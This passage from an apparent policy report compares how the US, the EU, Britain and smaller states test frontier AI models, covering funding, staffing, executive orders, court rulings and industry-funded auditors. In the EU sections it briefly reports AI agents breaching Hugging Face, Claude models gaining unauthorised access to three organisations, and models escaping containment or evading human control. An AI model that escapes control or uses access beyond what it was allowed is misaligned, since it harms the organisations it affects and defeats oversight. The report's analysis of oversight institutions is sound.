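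According to IFP, NIST has about $1.1 billion for its core research and services, and its leaders can move roughly 70% of that between programmes. They could therefore fund the centre fully without a new law, but other laboratories would lose money. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of NIST's work, including the centre's. Donations from developers, however, would give them some influence over the body that tests their models, because they could stop giving.

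### Hiring from developers

The centre competes with developers for staff but pays government salaries. IFP bases its calculations on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. This is almost exactly the most that British testers below senior level can earn. IFP thinks senior researchers would need higher pay, which NIST can offer under special hiring rules.

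The people who already know how to test frontier models often work for the companies that build them. A public evaluator needs to be independent of both the industry and politicians, so that it doesn't go easy on developers or fit its findings to what politicians would like to hear. Hiring staff from developers raises doubts about both kinds of independence.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the centre. He was gone after four days, and Axios reported that he had been pushed out. Mitchell reported that the department picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The only reason a department official gave was a wish to move in a different direction. At the time Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon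 use its models without restrictions, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. If that is why Burns lost the job, his link to Anthropic counted against him because the administration disliked the company.

Someone worried about regulatory capture could have had the opposite objection to Burns, that he might be too kind to Anthropic. Federal ethics rules try to prevent such favouritism by normally keeping officials out of any specific matter involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A separate criminal law bars them from official matters in which they have a financial interest, which can include shares in a developer. A tester hired from Anthropic can spend the first year on Google's models, but a director is harder to spare. Two months after Burns left, the government and Anthropic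 were fighting over Fable 5. Had he stayed, he might have needed special permission to work on the dispute, just when his knowledge would have been most useful.

People also object to recruits for their opinions. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped invent a standard method of training models with human feedback. Before the appointment, the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees opposed it because they feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

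Choosing a director from outside the AI companies did not bring stability. Fall, a scientist who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November. A new director can learn from the existing staff, but if the staff leave too, the centre loses their tacit knowledge and the next recruits have to get it from the developers again.

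### How Executive Order 14409 works

In June 2026 Trump gave much of the government's AI testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, tells them to set up a process for testing frontier models before release. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days. The process has five steps:

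1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of how well a model can hack.
2. The government sets a threshold on these tests, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the definition.
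4. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, which would have been long compared with the gaps between some new models. Even 30 days is enough for much testing if the tests already exist. But a hard test like the British institute's Zero Energy takes months to build, so evaluators have to do most of the work before the developer hands over the model.

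The order covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition, though the centre's agreements with developers could still cover it. The order doesn't name the centre, and the Commerce Department's only role is to be consulted, through NIST's director. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

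There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It breaks into foreign computer systems and protects American ones, so its staff know a lot about what a real attack needs. It can also build tests from secret information that the centre couldn't easily use. But the agency is not a neutral judge, because it has its own use for models that hack well. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. The NSA's interest might not make it lenient, and could even lead it to favour tight limits on who else gets a model.

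The main published criticism comes from Mingyan Liu, who objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider with the right expertise can catch mistakes. The order's wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether the director has both powers. Several agencies develop the tests, and "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both.

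The Food and Drug Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and many other regulators also write the rules they apply. But they publish those rules, so a company can complain that it has met the standard and a critic can complain that a rival has not. When the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the director has treated two developers alike. The designation has little legal effect, since developers don't have to hand over a model that receives it. But they may find it hard to refuse, having seen the government take Fable off the market ten days after Trump signed the order.

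Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the standards, while the government makes the final decision. These centres have staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which also controls the NSA, so they would find it easier to resist a developer than to contradict the NSA's director. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, who gain a commercial advantage from seeing a model early.

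### The order to stop publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The centre could still test models and share its findings inside the government. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

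The security case for this is reasonable but limited. If a report shows that one model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of system, attackers will know which model to get. Developers may train on published test questions, deliberately or not, which would make later scores less meaningful. Some tests may also use unfixed flaws in the government's own systems.

But these are reasons to withhold particular details, not to stop publishing reports altogether, as the centre did. The British institute keeps its most sensitive methods secret but still publishes how often a model succeeded, which is enough for a hospital or a bank to know it should improve its defences. It is also hard to see why the rules of the process should be secret, since publishing the deadlines and the grounds for choosing partners would not help anyone attack a computer. The White House finalised the voluntary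 framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

Support for publishing came from both the President's party and the industry. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported its role, but asked them to let the centre publish its research where possible. He pointed out that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned American companies about unsafe models, and that outside researchers build on its findings. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a few days before the pause became public. A developer can benefit from a public test if it expects to do well or wants proof that a rival did worse.

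In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. They had not resumed by early November.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the change partly formalised an existing arrangement.

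On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who did not want to be named, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the administration would alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry, which it has largely left to police itself. Others thought working closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

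A small office inside NIST can produce excellent tests that nobody with power reads. In June 2026, the officials who restricted Fable 5 seem to have acted before the centre had checked how dangerous the jailbreak was. If its staff had been in the White House that week, they might have prevented the mistake. But staff who report to the President's advisers every week soon learn which findings are welcome, and may start to soften the others without being asked.

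The British institute is formally no more independent of politicians than the American centre, but it publishes many of its results, including an account of its own accident in July, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if its findings start to follow the government's wishes. The American centre has lost most of that protection. If it starts publishing again, and some of its reports embarrass the administration or a developer the administration likes, the more hopeful reading will be more plausible. More funding alone wouldn't show that this reading is right, because a president can also pay for advice he likes.

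### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress's standard way of protecting experts from the President used to be to put an agency under a group of commissioners and let the President remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The NRC has a rule of this kind, as did the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging neglect. He told them keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

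In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against Slaughter. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so he must be able to remove at will the officials who use it on his behalf. Otherwise, they said, voters could not hold him responsible for what those officials did. The majority overruled a 1935 precedent and doubted that independence from the President leads to government by neutral experts, since it may only make an agency more obedient to Congress. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution contains no rule about removal and that the decision upset more than a century of practice.

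The AI testing centre's directors never had this protection, so the ruling did not change their position, but it matters for anyone who wants to replace the centre with a stronger body. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a legal analysis for members of Congress, concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect the heads of commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue companies on the government's behalf. An AI regulator would need at least some of those powers. Congress could still create one, but the President could fire its leaders for blocking a model he wanted on the market or for failing to block one he disliked.

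The Court left room for exceptions. In a separate case decided the same day, it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of that institution's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. The Court also accepted that an agency with no executive power might fall outside the rule, and it cited an earlier case in which it had treated gathering and reporting information differently from enforcing the law. A body that only tested the models developers gave it and published the results might therefore qualify for protection. Nobody has tested this in court, and a legal right to demand a model might make the body executive.

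If that reading is right, Congress could not give a body enough power to stop a release and also protect it from the President. A protected body might be able only to inform people. The NRC's experience may be a guide, since its commissioners have probably now lost their protection too.

The ruling also left open how far the President's power to dismiss officials extends below the heads of agencies. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may affect the rules that protect ordinary civil servants from dismissal. Those rules may matter more to a testing centre than its director's position, because the testers are the ones who would refuse to change a result.

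### What Congress could still do

Congress could put testers in the legislative branch, as it did with OTA, where the President could not fire them. They could test models and report on them but could not enforce anything, and they would need developers' consent or a new law to get access. OTA's fate suggests they would be safe only as long as the majority party wanted to pay for them. OTA's 1995 budget of $22 million was more than the AI centre receives today, even before adjusting for inflation.

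Money from industry would reduce that risk, since developers might keep a testing body running through a hostile Congress, as OpenAI's support for the centre suggests. But they would expect it to listen to them in return. A compulsory fee is safer than a donation because a company cannot withhold it after a bad result. The NRC already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, though this doesn't protect the money from politicians, because Congress still decides how much the agency may spend.

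The Congressional Research Service also lists ways to make an agency harder for one party to control, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. These would slow the agency down, a serious drawback when a developer is waiting to release a model. Congress might do more good with a simpler rule requiring a testing body to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, with a classified annex for details that would help attackers. The Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies do their work. The President could still dismiss the director, but officials could no longer lawfully block the reports just by ordering staff not to publish them.

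## Legal powers to demand answers, and the staff to use them: the European Union and smaller states

Government testers in Britain and the United States see only the models that developers agree to show them. The European Union gives its examiners a legal right to see models and can fine developers that refuse. The examiners work for the AI Office, which the European Commission (the EU's executive arm) set up in 2024 to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

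### Developers' duties and the dates

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, so the rules cover every frontier model on the EU market. Developers must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that acts outside human control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

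They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission should therefore hear about some models before they are released.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land. This exception should matter little, because developers replace frontier models so quickly. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). When the amendment was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay did not directly affect the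 Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot take over a company's network, and the AI Office doubts it. The office could proceed as follows:

1. It can start with a "structured dialogue", in which it discusses the developer's tests and safeguards with the company. This step is optional.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must explain why it is asking, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
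3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests.
4. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce it under Article 93. The same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
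5. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or refusing to provide access, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so it doesn't have to prove that the model itself is dangerous.

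The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted less than two weeks before its powers began. Examiners can ask for source code, the model's weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logging of their activity, so the company cannot learn which weaknesses they are looking for. The developer's reply to the preliminary findings can be at most 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. That limit gives some protection against the flood of technical information that Wendy Wagner described, although a company could still put a lot in the annexes.

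The procedure could be slow compared with the pace of new models. But in an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. The American officials who restricted Fable 5 had no comparable procedure to follow.

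### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found the requests more complicated than their label, "simple", suggests, and noted that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency.

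The Commission's public language then became sharper. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and Claude models' unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were not enough.

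Its questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. A developer might prefer not to volunteer a complete list of such cases, but under Article 91, leaving one out could lead to a fine.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that it regulates models on the EU market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model. The breach also happened in July, before the Commission could enforce the rules. Even a strong right to information may not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

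By early December 2026, there was no public record of an Article 92 evaluation, corrective measure or fine against a developer of general-purpose models. The known cases had not gone past the second step. Any fine would also be a political decision, since the AI Office is part of the Commission, whose large fines on American technology companies have already annoyed Trump.

### The AI Office's staff

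Counts of the AI Office's staff differ, partly because they cover different groups. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The safety and compliance units had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

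The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it doesn't have to enforce anything. The AI Office's safety unit is less than half that size, and the office has already sent questions to over 30 developers. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office is hiring, but the new staff may not arrive soon. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor developers. In its recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission expected about 40 posts to open during 2027 if the budget allowed. Some of these posts are for lawyers, paralegals and administrators rather than testers.

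The terms are not generous for people developers also want to hire. Recruits get a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to at most six years, so even the best testers eventually have to leave, taking their tacit knowledge with them. They must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass the EU's standard tests for contract staff. These conditions exclude most of the British and American specialists who already do this work. The office has still attracted some good people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, and that the safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, an Oxford researcher.

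### The scientific panel and outside evaluators

The Act also gives the AI Office a panel of outside scientists, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Its 60 members serve two-year terms, and most work at universities, according to the European Commission. Thirteen are listed as nationals of countries outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States. The panel can therefore include people the AI Office could not hire for its new posts.

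The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert allows, but does not require, the AI Office to evaluate the model without first finding that the developer's documents are insufficient. Panel members can also ask the Commission to request information they need for their work. This makes it harder for a danger to go unexamined because the office's staff missed it or its managers preferred not to know. Engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission who doubted the rules on reactor cooling had no such formal route.

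So far the panel has mainly given advice. It met on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control, and then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the November meeting, members were still deciding what to do first on subjects such as hacking and biological risks. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no alert.

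The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired several outside organisations, including METR, to help its officials spot signs that models might evade human control. Contractors can supply skills that the civil service lacks, but the best ones often have links with developers. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. That would not automatically rule METR out of testing an OpenAI model, but OpenAI could cite the credits to question METR's independence.

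### Testing sandboxes and national authorities

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build with AI. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a report citing a European Parliament briefing.

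Member states must also set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) that national authorities have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment", depending on the country. The researchers, most of them at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, built a software tool to help authorities, companies and technical experts work together. It runs tests from a catalogue and shows the results on a shared dashboard.

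The team developed the tool in three rounds and asked people at events what they thought of it. They first described the idea informally to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical ones really understood it. Next they showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included national authorities. Finally, they presented an improved version to 30 people in a conference session and 40 more in individual conversations. They took notes on the discussions and left a proper evaluation for later.

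This design can reveal what confuses people about a tool, but it cannot measure how much expertise authorities have. The remark about the authorities' expertise is plausible, but it comes from the team's experience of assessing AI systems with industry partners, not from a survey, and the paper gives no figures by country. The researchers also have a stake in the problem because they built a tool to solve it.

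They also argue that the main problem in a sandbox is making sense of information rather than a lack of it. For example, 99% accuracy in detecting objects may be good enough for a security camera but not for a car that has to avoid pedestrians. An official who has every test result still has to know what they mean for the people the system affects. The European Parliament has also warned that companies might choose the countries with the least strict sandboxes.

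### Singapore and South Korea

A small country outside the EU cannot rely on the AI Office. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024, and South Korea opened one at a government research institute later that year. According to the OECD, both belong to an international network of such bodies, in which the AI Office represents the Commission.

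In early 2025 the Singaporean institute led a joint test of two models that anyone can download. Participants from nine members of the network, including South Korea, Japan, Kenya and the EU, tested whether the models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages, from English and Korean to Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime and other kinds of harm. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied between languages and types of harm. A British or American team working alone could easily have missed this, because noticing a bad translation or a wrong grade takes fluent speakers.

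A second project that year tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models.

South Korea also has an AI law, which took effect in January 2026. It lets officials demand materials and inspect companies, but it caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A large developer could treat a fine that small as a minor expense. The EU's cap is at least €15 million, which is hundreds of times higher.

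### What countries can and cannot share

Countries save the most by sharing work that has to be done only once. The British institute's Zero Energy network took five months to build, and ten countries could use it with little more work than one country would need. Each country can also contribute something the others lack, as the Korean speakers did. However, a shared test leaks more easily, and if it has a flaw, every country that relies on it will make the same mistake.

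A small state cannot borrow another country's access so easily. The language test used public models, so no developer had to agree to it, but the developer of an unreleased model may have agreed to show it only to Britain. The AI Act allows the Commission to pass confidential information to foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement, but Singapore's institute is part of a university, not a regulator. Partners also cannot decide for Singapore how much risk its banks and hospitals should accept.

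The international network can share methods but cannot make a developer answer questions. Pooling goes further inside the EU because the member states have given one body legal authority over all of their markets. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, could hardly threaten OpenAI with a ban by itself, and would struggle to hire 40 people who can test frontier models. Through the AI Office, it shares the power to make that threat, and the staff to test the models, with the other member states.

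### What a right to information is worth

Skilled testers without legal powers can find a problem they are unable to explain. The British institute, for example, lacked the information it needed from Anthropic to check its suspicion about Mythos 5's safety training. The AI Office could demand that information if this were necessary to judge Anthropic's compliance. The Office also has less reason than the institute to avoid annoying a developer.

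The powers help even officials with little expertise, because a developer that misleads them risks a fine. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could gain €100 million by leaving a bad test result out of its answer. If the Commission would impose the maximum fine of €1.2 billion, hiding the result makes financial sense only when the chance of being caught is below about 8%. But if the result would keep a profitable model off the market, hiding it might be worth €1 billion, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed about 83% to deter the company. Officials who cannot tell when test results are incomplete would have to depend on a whistleblower to make detection that likely.

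Officials also need expertise to ask the right questions, because Article 91 requires them to specify what information they want. Anyone can ask for a list of models that escaped containment, but an official has to know what can change a test's result to ask how many tokens each test allowed or whether the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

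## Giving the judgement to private auditors or an industry-funded body

Every public testing body described so far has had trouble hiring or keeping people who understand frontier models. A government could avoid some of that trouble by leaving the testing to private organisations that don't build models. The industry could pay for one central body to test everyone's models, or the government could approve competing private auditors for developers to hire. Choosing either arrangement means accepting Schmidt's premise that most of the expertise will stay in the private sector, but rejecting his conclusion that the companies should set their own limits.

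Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of the leading developers, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release. Each had proposed a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to the most dangerous systems.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposed an American standards body under federal oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, since the body would have to attract world-class staff and pay for a great deal of computing.

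The body would design tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on those that affect national security. Its benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models, and weaker models from start-ups or universities would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

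Hassabis did not say how many board seats developers would get, who would decide when the voluntary stage was over, or whether a developer could appeal if its model failed. He wrote that the economic and philosophical questions AI raises should not "be left to technologists alone". Setting a pass mark for a dangerous model also means deciding how much risk the public should accept, but the only board members he mentioned were technical experts and open-source representatives.

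Other insiders liked the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, while Altman and Musk both called it "thoughtful". Even Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like a licensing regime, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio was more critical and wanted a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory, as well as independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

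### The Treasury's plan

The Trump administration was already working on something similar. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it in July, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan was meant to please both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and developers annoyed by the improvised restrictions on Fable and Sol. It would give both industries a larger part in setting safety standards. Officials had not settled who would pay, what the tests would cover or what the SEC would do.

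Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and partly runs to write and enforce its own rules. That authority qualifies the SEC legally to supervise AI testing, but it seems an odd choice because its staff are experts in securities.

By mid-September the plan seems to have changed. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wrote that the Treasury's proposed body would report to a Treasury official. That week Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he and the companies signed the self-policing accord, which created no testing body and left each company to bring in its own auditor. Neither Hassabis's body nor the Treasury's appears to exist yet.

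### How FINRA works

Both plans copied the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The firms fund it through fees, and most must belong to it to do business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules. If FINRA fines a broker for selling risky investments to a pensioner who could not afford the losses, the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

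The SEC used to have a smaller role. An article from the Cato Institute traces the arrangement to a 1934 law that let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to approve or review many more of the private bodies' rules and punishments. More recently, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the case.

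An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have at least as much power over a company as FINRA has. Courts generally let private bodies help regulate only if public officials have the final say. If a developer appealed a failed test, an official would therefore have to decide whether the test was sound. The industry could pay for routine tests, but the government would still need its own experts for the hardest and most expensive disputes.

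The Cato article recommends dividing the testing among several private bodies, each under the agency that already deals with the relevant danger, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. The government's AI testing centre would set the thresholds and minimum tests for all of them. Only public officials could block a release or force a developer to disclose something, unless an agency promptly reviewed the private body's decision. The article acknowledges that developers might try to get the most lenient body to examine them.

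### The case for an industry-funded body

The best argument for an industry-funded body is that it could afford good staff. If ten companies each paid $10 million a year, it would have more than six times the budget of the American testing centre, and it would not be bound by federal pay scales. Congress could not close it by cutting its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. A single tester could also compare unreleased models from rival developers, and compulsory rules would stop a careless company from undercutting a careful one. Lawfare points out that part of the structure already exists, since every major developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. However, the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

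Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body like FINRA could work if Congress or the administration designs it well. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, the government's standards agency. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, their first condition, which Hassabis did not include, is to separate three jobs and fund each separately: defining what "safe" means, building the testing tools, and running the tests. AI companies could help pay for shared tools, but none of their money should go towards writing the standards.

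They also identify problems that FINRA never had to solve:

- Developers now grant access release by release, under confidentiality agreements. Without guaranteed access, the body could test only what it was allowed to see.
- Its staff would handle unreleased models from every major developer, making it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.
- Foreign governments might not accept an American body funded by American companies, and the public might not trust one that ignored jobs and privacy.
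- There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model.

FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members. But public members can acquire interests of their own, so a board that starts out independent may not stay that way.

### Objections from finance

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could do part of the work but objects to making it the whole system. He worries about locking in an arrangement that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

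Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid rating agencies to judge how safe those securities were. The agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators.

FINRA's record is also open to criticism. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thought its fines were so low that some large firms would rather pay them from time to time than spend enough on following the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but it did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has some interest in finding misconduct because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, and one year is a short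 trial for a new rule.

Public regulators fail in similar ways. FINRA and the SEC both missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud until he confessed in 2008. These examples don't show whether an industry-funded body is more likely to fail this way than a public agency with the same staff and powers.

### A market in licensed auditors

If only one body tests AI systems and its methods are poor, there are no other results to reveal the flaws. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, recommend a competitive market instead. They first distinguish government's lack of technical knowledge from companies' lack of democratic authority to decide what risks the rest of society should take.

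In their design, the government sets a required outcome, such as a limit on how much a model may add to the risk of a biological attack. Private bodies called independent verification organisations then apply for licences to check whether models meet that requirement. Each must show that it is independent and that its methods are credible. The licensed organisations, not the developers, design and run the tests. The government can withdraw a licence if an organisation misleads it, loses its independence or uses out-of-date methods.

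Developers would have several reasons to pay for verification. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer with a verified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and governments could refuse to buy unverified models. Freedman has an interest in the idea's success because he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes it.

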